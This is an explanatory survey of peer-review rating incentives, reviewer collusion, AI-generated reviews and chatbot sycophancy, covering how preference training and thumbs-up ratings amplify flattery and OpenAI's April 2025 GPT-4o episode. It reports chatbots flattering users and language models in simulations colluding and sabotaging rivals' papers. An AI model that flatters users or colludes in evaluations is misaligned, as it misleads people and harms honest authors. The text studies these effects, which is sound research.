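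Review becomes two-way when authors also rate the reviews they receive. Organisers could use those ratings to reward careful reviewers and stop inviting careless ones. ARR, a reviewing service for conferences such as EMNLP, now also collects data on the problems that authors flag in reviews.

Authors normally know a reviewer's verdict before they rate the review, so they could retaliate or show outcome-induced bias even when reviewers are anonymous. Reviewers who expect to be rated might also score papers more generously in the hope of a good rating.

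### How authors rate reviews of their own papers

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) measured how a review's verdict affected authors' ratings of that review at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. In the study, 7,740 volunteers made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews, rating each review's overall quality from one to seven.

| Evaluators | Number | Reviews they evaluated |
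|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3,429 | Reviews of up to two of their own papers |
| Other reviewers | 2,395 | Their fellow reviewers' reviews of one paper |
| Meta-reviewers | 493 | Reviews of one paper they were handling |
| External reviewers | 1,423 | Reviews of one paper they had not handled |

The last three groups had no paper of their own at stake, and their ratings were not strongly linked to the score the reviewer had given the paper. Authors' ratings clearly rose with that score.

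Reviews that recommend rejection might simply be worse, for example because reviewers rush through papers they dislike. Goldberg and colleagues checked this using ratings from non-authors. They looked for cases where an author had rated both a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. The longer review could be at most one and a half times the length of the shorter one. Each review also needed at least two ratings from non-authors, and the averages of those ratings had to be within one point of each other.

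This left 418 pairs. Authors rated the unfavourable review 1.41 points lower on average, and they preferred the favourable one in 82% of pairs, counting each tie as half. The matching allowed non-authors to rate the favourable review at most one point higher. Even if they had done so in every pair, a gap of 0.41 points would remain.

The comparison is observational, because nobody assigned the verdicts at random. Authors know their papers better than outsiders do, and some may have been right that a critical reviewer misread a proof. But they had little reason to rate strategically, since their ratings had no consequences for the reviewers or the papers. Outcome-induced bias therefore explains the gap better than an exchange of favours.

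The study also included a randomised experiment on the length of reviews. The researchers took ten reviews and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding any information, for instance by copying the paper's abstract into the summary. They randomly assigned each of 458 external reviewers to score either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Because the assignment was random, differences between the evaluators can't explain this result, except by chance.

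| Question | Authors: favourable minus unfavourable review | External reviewers: padded minus original review |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Understanding of the paper (5-point scale) | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Coverage of all required aspects (5-point scale) | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Support for its claims (5-point scale) | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| Constructive feedback (5-point scale) | 1.15 | 0.37 |

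Padding a review mainly made it seem to cover more, while the review's verdict shifted authors' answers to every question by about a point. This suggests that a favourable verdict improves an author's overall impression of the review.

A randomised test of the verdict's effect would have to attach false scores to real reviews, which no conference could reasonably do. Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, ran a similar test with cover letters for a fictitious job. Each of their 137 participants wrote a letter, received harsh criticism generated by GPT-4, and was told at random that the letter had scored four or two out of five. On a scale from one (extremely negative) to seven (extremely positive), those with the high score rated the feedback 4.93 and those with the low score 3.81. This isn't direct evidence that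 a good score makes criticism seem more competent, because participants rated how positive the feedback was, and the score was part of what they had received.

Ratings from people with nothing at stake are also unreliable. When two NeurIPS evaluators rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a model that splits each rating into the quality of the review, the evaluator's leniency and noise. They estimated that quality accounts for about 34% of the variation in individual ratings from non-authors and about 31% in those from authors. Leniency varied more among authors than within the other groups, but some of that may be outcome-induced bias, because an author who received only recommendations to reject would look like a harsh rater.

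Averaging over several papers reduces noise but not the effect of the verdict. Suppose two equally careful reviewers each handle five papers, and one recommends rejecting four while the other recommends rejecting two. With a gap of 1.41 points per rejection, the stricter reviewer's average would be about 0.56 points lower, which matches the effect of the padding. Organisers could try to correct for this with the method Wang and colleagues proposed for student evaluations, or collect the ratings before authors know the verdict.

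### Rating a review before seeing its score

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose releasing each review in two stages:

1. Reviewers write their reviews as usual. The conference also generates an AI review, which only the authors will see.
2. Authors receive the first part of each review, containing the summary, the paper's strengths and any clarifying questions.
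3. They rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions show careful reading. They can also flag a review that looks AI-generated, using the conference's own AI review for comparison.
4. The conference releases the weaknesses and the score. Authors can no longer change their ratings.
5. Authors and reviewers discuss the paper as usual. The meta-reviewer sees the authors' ratings of each review, along with the reviewer's average across all the papers they reviewed.

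Reviewers with high ratings would earn digital badges for their academic profiles. Those with consistently low ratings could lose the right to review or face limits on submitting their own papers.

If authors can't tell what the verdict is, the proposal prevents both retaliation for a low score and outcome-induced bias. It also gives reviewers no reason to raise the score itself, because authors submit their ratings before they see it. Airbnb's simultaneous reveal works similarly, except that here only the authors need to rate without seeing the other side's score.

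However, reviewers already know their verdict when they write the first part, and the text may reveal it. Two lines of faint praise followed by "Why is there no comparison with the standard method?" suggest a rejection. An author with four reviews can also compare them and guess which reviewer liked the paper least. Outcome-induced bias could then return in a weaker form, and a terse but favourable reviewer might be rated poorly because the author guessed wrong. A trial could measure this by asking authors to guess each score before its release and checking whether their ratings follow their guesses.

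Reviewers could also earn better ratings by exaggerating a paper's strengths, even if they go on to recommend rejection. Kim and colleagues would limit the length of the first part, and the experiment with padded reviews supports such a limit. They also expect authors to give low ratings to reviews that merely list positive points. But even short praise can be effective. Yang and colleagues gave some participants a summary of about 50 words that put the same criticism in a positive light, and those participants considered both the feedback and the reviewer fairer.

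Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, raises the more basic objection that authors would have to rate a review without seeing its criticisms, even though its value depends largely on whether those criticisms are sound. A reviewer who summarises a paper well and then rejects it for a bad reason would still get a good rating. Zhong notes that Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and suspects that bad negative reviews are what most authors complain about.

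Someone other than the author could judge the criticisms instead. Zhong proposes a system of points that reviewers earn and redeem across conferences. A standard review might earn one point and an outstanding one three more, and 100 points might be exchanged for free registration. Fellow reviewers and area chairs would decide when a reviewer loses points for a bad review. At NeurIPS, neither group's ratings of reviews depended much on the review's verdict, although the ratings had no consequences.

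Both position papers argue mainly from incentives. Kim and colleagues recommend a large survey of authors and reviewers, then a pilot at a workshop or small conference track.

### Authors who rate AI reviews

Kim and colleagues considered chatbot-written reviews superficial, and wanted the AI review partly to deter reviewers from submitting them. Later in 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 edition. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It used GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable model, to check each paper in five stages, write a review, and criticise and revise its draft. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation.

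AAAI surveyed authors and reviewers about each review and received 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine questions. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

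These comparisons don't separate authors' satisfaction with a review from their reaction to its verdict. Human reviews came with scores, and authors could resent a recommendation to reject. The AI review made no recommendation, which alone could make it look better.

Suppose 70 of every 100 human reviews recommend rejection, and authors rate those reviews one point lower than favourable ones, roughly the gap at NeurIPS on similar five-point questions. The average human review then loses 0.7 points. If authors rate the AI's reviews, which give no verdict, like favourable ones, the AI scores 0.7 points higher than human reviewers without being any better. If authors rate them halfway between favourable and unfavourable reviews, the advantage is 0.2 points.

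Biswas and colleagues split authors' thoroughness ratings by whether the paper was accepted. Authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, and their ratings of human reviews varied more. But individual reviewers can disagree with the final decision on a paper. A closer test would compare an author's rating of the AI review separately with their ratings of a favourable and an unfavourable human review of the same paper.

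Reviewers and meta-reviewers provide a partial check on the authors' ratings, because they weren't rating reviews of their own papers. They also tended to prefer the AI reviews, but by smaller margins than authors did. Outcome-induced bias would produce that difference, though authors may also care more about detailed suggestions for revising their papers. All respondents knew which reviews the AI wrote. Only 575 responses came from authors rating an AI review, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

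Biswas and colleagues also tested the system without relying on satisfaction ratings. They used a language model to plant 783 errors in published papers and counted how many the reviews caught. The full system caught 64%, compared with 43% when the model received a single prompt. Two people inspected 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to mention. The test compares two AI systems, so it can't show whether authors were right to prefer AI reviews to human ones.

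### AI feedback on drafts

At the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference, an AI tool checked submitted reviews for vague or unprofessional remarks and emailed the reviewers optional suggestions. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a reviewer had written that a paper might not suit the conference, and the tool suggested explaining why.

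ICLR's organisers tested an AI tool that gives reviewers feedback in a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews. According to Chen and colleagues, the tool made suggestions on 43% of the reviews, and reviewers revised about a quarter. The revised reviews were clearer and more informative, and authors and reviewers engaged more with each other. The trial mostly measured what people did after receiving feedback, so it counted a reviewer who disliked the tool but followed its advice as a success.

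Chen and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. This resistance may be justified, since the reviewer has read the paper closely and the tool might have misunderstood it. But a suggestion is also mild criticism of the reviewer's work, and people may rate a tool lower because it criticised them. Asking uninvolved researchers to rate the same suggestions would help distinguish between the two explanations, as it did at NeurIPS.

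ICML, another machine learning conference, offered authors AI feedback before they submitted their papers in January 2026. Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 papers, and only their authors could see the comments. The feedback came without a decision from the conference, although a list of serious flaws can disappoint authors as much as a low score. The conference surveyed authors after the programme ended. If they already knew whether their papers had been accepted, the decision could still have affected how they remembered the tool.

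### Reviewers who trade favours

Even when nobody rates the reviews, two authors may review each other's papers. Large conferences let reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, and software then assigns papers using these bids and an estimate of each reviewer's expertise. Two reviewers who bid on each other's papers are more likely to be assigned them, which would let them exchange high scores.

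*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which researchers look for strangers willing to make such a deal. According to *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), AAAI also reported signs of coordinated bidding for its 2027 conference. These reports show that some people try to trade favours, but not how often they succeed. Colluders hide their intentions, and nobody can rerun a conference without the colluders, so researchers use mathematical models and simulations instead.

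Xing and Brian ask why strangers would keep their promises. Suppose an inflated review is worth 10 to the author, while writing one lowers the reviewer's payoff by 2 because of the effort and risk of punishment. Once each has received the other's paper, their payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner inflates | Partner reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| You inflate | 8 | −2 |
| You review honestly | 10 | 0 |

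You gain 2 by reviewing honestly, whatever your partner does. A larger reward for publishing doesn't change this, because your review doesn't affect the one you get. Both partners can foresee the betrayal, so in a single round they should never make the deal.

The deal can survive if the partners expect to meet again. Conference deadlines recur every few months, authors always see the reviews of their own papers, and the group where the partners met may remember who cheated. In a simplified version where one betrayal ends the partnership, keeping the promise earns 8 every round, while breaking it earns 10 once. If the next round is worth a fraction δ of the current one, cooperation pays when

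8 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.2.

If a language model writes the inflated review and halves the effort required to 1, the threshold falls to 0.1. The full model is less favourable to colluders, because a partner might bid on the paper and still not get it. Xing and Brian argue that random assignment makes this problem worse for colluders, since nobody can tell whether a partner who didn't get the paper had bid on it.

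In their simulated conference, a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Colluders' papers displaced 70 papers by honest authors, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, so an organiser who looked only at overall quality would miss the unfairness.

AAAI responded to the reported coordination by preventing two reviewers from reviewing each other's papers. Three people can evade that rule by reviewing in a circle, like the friends Priya, Quentin and Rosa in the peer-grading example. Confirmed colluders risk a ban of several years or having their papers rejected without review.

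Zhou and colleagues simulated the whole review process for a conference with 100 synthetic papers, using language models to play 140 reviewers based on real researchers' profiles. They kept the papers and assignment rules the same but varied the reviewers' instructions. In one version all the reviewers were honest, and in the others some belonged to rings of two or three and were told to favour each other's papers. Coordinated bidding more than doubled how often ring members got the papers they wanted, and they scored those papers about two points higher out of ten than honest reviewers did. The effect on the conference as a whole was modest. Because the models were told to collude, the two-point gap reflects how they followed instructions and can't be used to estimate what human colluders do.

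Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, examined whether larger conferences are safer from collusion. In most of their simulations, the reviewers were simple programs that chose whatever they expected would get more of their papers accepted. Each paper had four reviewers, roughly the top 27% were accepted, and members of a collusion ring could give each other the highest score. The table shows the share of a ring's papers accepted because of collusion when the pool had 10,000 reviewers.

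| Size of ring | Random assignment | 10% of allies' bids granted | 30% of allies' bids granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 0.055% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| 20 members | 0.243% | 42.7% | 71.0% |

Random assignment protects a large conference for the same reason that it protects a large online course. An author in a ring of 20 has 19 allies, so the expected number of allies among a paper's four reviewers is 4 × 19 / 9,999, or about 0.008. With bidding, the size of the pool stops mattering. If each ally's bid succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one does is

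1 − 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 86%,

however many other reviewers there are. To keep that chance below 10%, the conference could grant only about one in 180 such bids. It can't tell which bids come from allies, so in practice it would have to limit the chance that any reviewer gets a particular paper.

Such limits also affect honest reviewers, who get fewer papers that match their expertise. Xing and Brian cite earlier work that put the loss in match quality at 5–15%. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, found a similar trade-off in simulations of an open publishing network that judges authors by the weakest of several reputation signals. Collusion rings lost rank, but honest authors' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely.

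Reviewers can also mark down rivals, as students did in the drawing competition. In Li and colleagues' simulations, collusion mainly changed which papers were accepted, while sabotage made scores a poorer guide to quality. The two also reinforced each other, because pushing out a rival's paper frees a place, and a ring of five has more papers that might take it than a single author does.

Li and colleagues repeated part of the work with language models as reviewers. Under one set of rules, DeepSeek models in a ring sabotaged outsiders' papers in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for models outside the rings. For Qwen models the figures were 30% and 13%. Ring members were told to maximise the whole ring's acceptances, which gave them a reason for sabotage. When the researchers told them to count only their own papers, the rates fell to 39% for DeepSeek and 26% for Qwen,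 still well above the 12% and 15% for models outside the rings. The simple programs showed no such difference under that instruction, so the models seem to have treated outsiders worse than their goal required. Finding out whether human reviewers in a ring would do the same would require evidence from real conferences.

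## People rating chatbots that judge them

A student asks a chatbot whether their essay is any good. The chatbot praises the argument and suggests two small changes, and the student clicks the thumbs-up button. The developer may then use the click in preference training. The same can happen when someone asks about a business plan or who was at fault in a quarrel. In each case the user rates the chatbot after seeing its judgment, just as conference authors rate reviews of their own papers.

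Chatbots already tend to give more positive feedback on work that users say is their own. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) collected feedback from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on arguments, poems and mathematical work, and had another model compare the feedback with and without a remark from the user about who wrote the work. Among comparisons that showed a difference, the feedback with the remark was more positive in 79.5% of cases when the user claimed to have written the work, and in 45.6% when the user said they had not, which is close to the 50% expected if the remark had no effect.

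Preference training will encourage this kindness only if users rate kind verdicts more highly. Four research groups have tested whether users do, and the results depend largely on what the researchers compared the kind chatbot with.

### Telling people they were right or wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on quarrels for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They added a third when they published the work in *Science* under the same title (2026).

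In the first experiment, participants imagined they had written one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all four writers were in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. The added experiment was similar, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the live experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

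The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on seven-point scales when the AI took their side.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, AI or human label (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
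| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants had nothing to gain from flattering the chatbot, so outcome-induced bias is a more likely explanation than an exchange of favours. They also seem to have been sincere. Those whose chatbot took their side called it objective or fair about as often as those whose chatbot opposed them.

However, the two kinds of answer differed in more than their verdicts. In the imagined quarrels, GPT-4o had written the favourable replies itself, while the unfavourable ones followed a forum user's arguments. In the live chats, the unfavourable model condemned whatever the participant described. Some participants had probably behaved well and so had good reason to rate it low.

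The experiments also can't show whether approval raised ratings or disapproval lowered them, because there was no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral answers as implicit approval.

### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a chatbot that affirmed their views or a neutral one that presented several perspectives. They then rated four kinds of support.

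| Kind of support | Affirming chatbot's advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People felt better supported by the affirming chatbot but did not think it gave more useful information. At NeurIPS, by contrast, a favourable verdict raised authors' ratings of every aspect of a review.

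In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who collected only the overall preference would miss this difference, and training on those choices would make the model more affirming.

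The neutral chatbot may have been colder than the ones people normally use. Ibrahim and colleagues ran its answers through a language model a second time to remove any validating language, which could also have removed ordinary courtesy. Courtesy may therefore explain part of the affirming chatbot's advantage.

### Comparison with an ordinary chatbot

Naveed and Fain compared sycophantic chatbots with an ordinary one. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with three sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The soft version was supportive and criticised only gently, and the hard version agreed even when the user was wrong.

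They first tested the four versions on standard questions, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

| | Objective | Ordinary | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure from the user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
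| Sided with both parties to the same quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Respect, compared with the objective version | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with the objective version | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least, but they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. Alternatively, the ordinary model may already have been agreeable enough that more flattery did little to raise its ratings. If so, models would at some point stop getting higher ratings for being more sycophantic, but a developer who tried to make a model more candid would still get lower ones.

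These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy test used factual questions while participants rated policy discussions, where there was often no correct answer. Naveed and Fain also note that participants may have rated the objective version lower because of its tone.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, received feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the final emails about equally in all four groups. People who received the objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version. Candid feedback might help more with harder work than these emails, one of which only had to tell a shop that it had sent the wrong headphones.

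### Flattery that people notice

Excessive praise can make a chatbot less credible. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote AI replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels:

- **Critical:** questions the user's view.
- **Neutral:** neither supports nor opposes it.
- **Affirmative:** offers polite, limited support.
- **Sycophantic:** sides with the user and praises them.
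- **Hyper-sycophantic:** glorifies the user's view.

One questionnaire covered personal conflicts (501 valid respondents) and the other covered work conflicts (502). Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at the two sycophantic levels, most clearly for work conflicts. Perceived warmth usually followed a similar pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again at the most sycophantic level.

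This seems to contradict the experiments in which people preferred flattery, but these respondents were reading about other people's conflicts, and it's easier to notice when a chatbot is flattering someone else. The questionnaire also included an item on whether the AI was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", which may have made respondents suspicious. And each respondent read a series of replies, so the effusive ones would have stood out next to the restrained ones in a way they can't for a user who sees only one answer.

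The result also shows why experiments that compare only two versions of a chatbot can disagree. If people give mild support the highest ratings, they can rate a flattering chatbot above a harsh one but below a polite one. Mild support can also inflate a verdict, and people are unlikely to suspect this when a chatbot calls a weak essay "a solid start."

### How training enlarges a small preference

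Even a slight preference for praise can have a large effect on a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the two steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that cause this.

In the first step, the developer turns people's choices into a numerical reward for each answer. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring praise to criticism depends on the difference between their rewards:

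chance that praise wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward for praise − reward for criticism))

Suppose raters prefer praise to fair criticism 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so the gap between the two rewards must be ln(1.5), about 0.41.

In the second step, the developer adjusts the model to maximise

average reward − τ × (departure from the original model).

The departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities of giving each answer move away from the original ones. The penalty weight τ controls how much the model may change. For the model that maximises this expression,

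new odds of praise = old odds × e^(reward gap / τ).

Raters chose praise 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the original model was equally likely to praise or criticise the essay and τ is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving praise are e^(ln(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it praises the essay 98% of the time.

The table shows how often a model that starts at 50% would praise after training.

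| Raters prefer praise | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model praises exactly as often as raters prefer praise. With a smaller weight, it exaggerates their preference.

The calculation assumes that the developer has unlimited data, that the reward fits raters' choices perfectly, that training finds the best possible model, and that all praising answers get one reward and all critical answers another. Real training only approximates these conditions. The result also depends on the starting model. A model that originally praised the essay 1% of the time would do so about 37% of the time after the same training.

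The outcome is less obvious when raters like some kinds of praise and hate others. Suppose the original model has one critical answer and ten equally likely flattering ones. Nine of the flattering answers are mild, and raters prefer each to the criticism 60% of the time. The tenth calls the student a genius, and raters prefer it only 2% of the time. The average reward for flattery is then slightly lower than the reward for criticism, so very light training would make flattery a little rarer. With τ at 0.1, however, the tenth answer almost disappears, while the odds of each mild answer relative to the criticism grow 58-fold. Raters' dislike of gross flattery, which Yu and Rau observed, therefore doesn't prevent training from increasing the subtler kind.

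Developers can also apply a reward without retraining the model, by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward. If half of the model's answers praise the essay and those answers always get a slightly higher reward, the highest-reward answer of four will be praise 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because the selection depends only on which answer ranks highest.

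### Do real rewards favour agreement?

Raters' preferences don't always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which developers train to predict raters' choices. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction had the higher average for the rest.

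They split the questions into these two groups and had a model pick the highest-scoring of several answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy became more common in the first group and less common in the second. Preference training can therefore make a model more honest when raters value accuracy. Raters can also recognise a factual mistake more easily than an overpraised essay, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to personal judgements.

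Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the answer that shares it, while an independent rater might not. Thumbs-up buttons create this situation because the user who asked the question also rates the reply.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the essay example, the developer would subtract 0.41 from the reward for undeserved praise, leaving the model as likely to give such praise as before training. This is difficult because the developer has to know when praise is undeserved. Penalising all praise would also make the model less likely to tell good writers that their work was good.

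### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and hasn't published a test that removes the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven contributor.

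The update's results on standard tests looked good before its release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

That last check had a basic weakness because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs ratings and by users' choices between answers. If users give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, the flattery will look like an improvement. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on how much users liked the answers, just as researchers needed private scores to detect inflation on the labour site.

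By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### An exchange of favours without a bargain

When a chatbot praises users' work, they tend to rate its response more highly, and later versions trained on those ratings give more praise. This resembles an exchange of favours, but the chatbot need not remember the user or expect anything in return, and a student who approves of the praise may simply believe that the essay was good.

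Something similar to retaliation happens when disappointed users give fair criticism a thumbs-down. Training on those ratings makes the chatbot criticize less often, even if none of the users meant to punish it.

Simultaneous reveal would not help, because the model already answers without seeing the rating, and the user has to see the answer to rate it. An eBay buyer and seller traded ratings with each other, but one student's thumbs-up to a chatbot can also help inflate the verdict that another student gets from the model's next version.

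A chatbot that remembers its users could learn that a particular person responds well to praise, and the exchange of praise for high ratings could then again take place between one person and one chatbot. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.

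To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI still used people's preferences to train the router, the part of the system that chooses which model answers a question.

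OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some people had become attached to GPT-4o's agreeable style. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an announcement that the company was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. The new version would add small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

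OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Most people probably never change the default, so the low figure doesn't mean that everyone else preferred a less flattering model.

OpenAI had also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that this might not help much. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the other chatbots did, and they felt increasingly understood. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was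 (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Even after three weeks, users probably wouldn't take this lower satisfaction into account when rating the chatbot, because they have no reason to blame the chatbot for it.

Sycophancy still varied between companies' models in 2026. Yu and Rau had ten models respond to 20 real conflicts and then score one another's answers for sycophancy on a seven-point scale. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged more than 4.3. GPT-5.4 was in the middle and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Most models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work ones. The exact scores deserve some caution because AI judges and people had used the scale differently in an earlier part of the study.

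### Politeness and rapport

People may also rate a chatbot kindly out of politeness, regardless of how it rated their work. Nass, Moon and Carney tested this with ordinary computers in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better ratings than those who answered on another computer or on paper. The result was similar when the computers used speech. The participants seem to have softened their criticism of the computer, as people often do when they speak to someone directly.

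Some later studies did not find this effect. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) reported in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* that people were not polite towards small handheld computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, directly replicated an early experiment by Nass's group and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat only new technology this way.

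Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and hold conversations, so the politeness effect might have returned. The thumbs-up button is usually right below the chatbot's answer, much as the questions in 1999 appeared on the computer being rated. A developer could test for politeness by asking some users to rate an answer in the chat and others to rate it later on a separate page. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings in a survey after the conversation, which might have reduced any politeness.

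A friendly tone on its own seems to matter little. In the first experiment with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether a reply with the same content sounded like a close friend or a machine. The verdict affected both the ratings of quality and whether participants would use the AI again, but tone had no significant overall effect on either.

But participants in that experiment read a single reply to someone else's problem, which left little time for rapport. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral chatbot, though the increase was smaller for the neutral one. Neither chatbot had any memory of earlier conversations, so users can develop some rapport without it. It is harder to say whether this rapport makes them more lenient about bad advice, because the affirming chatbot differed from the neutral one both in what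 it said about their views and in how it made them feel.

### AI checks on the people who rate

Language models sometimes judge the people who rate them. Naveed and Fain used one to screen participants in both their studies. In the policy discussions, it checked whether each message was relevant before passing it to the chatbot, and irrelevant messages did not count towards the required number of exchanges. In the email study, it checked whether the final drafts showed genuine effort.

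A participant whose message failed the check might have rated the chatbot lower out of annoyance. This is unlikely to explain the objective version's low ratings, because all four versions had the same screening. Participants did not rate the screening model in return, and their answers did not train the chatbot, so the screening was a quality check and not a two-way rating system.

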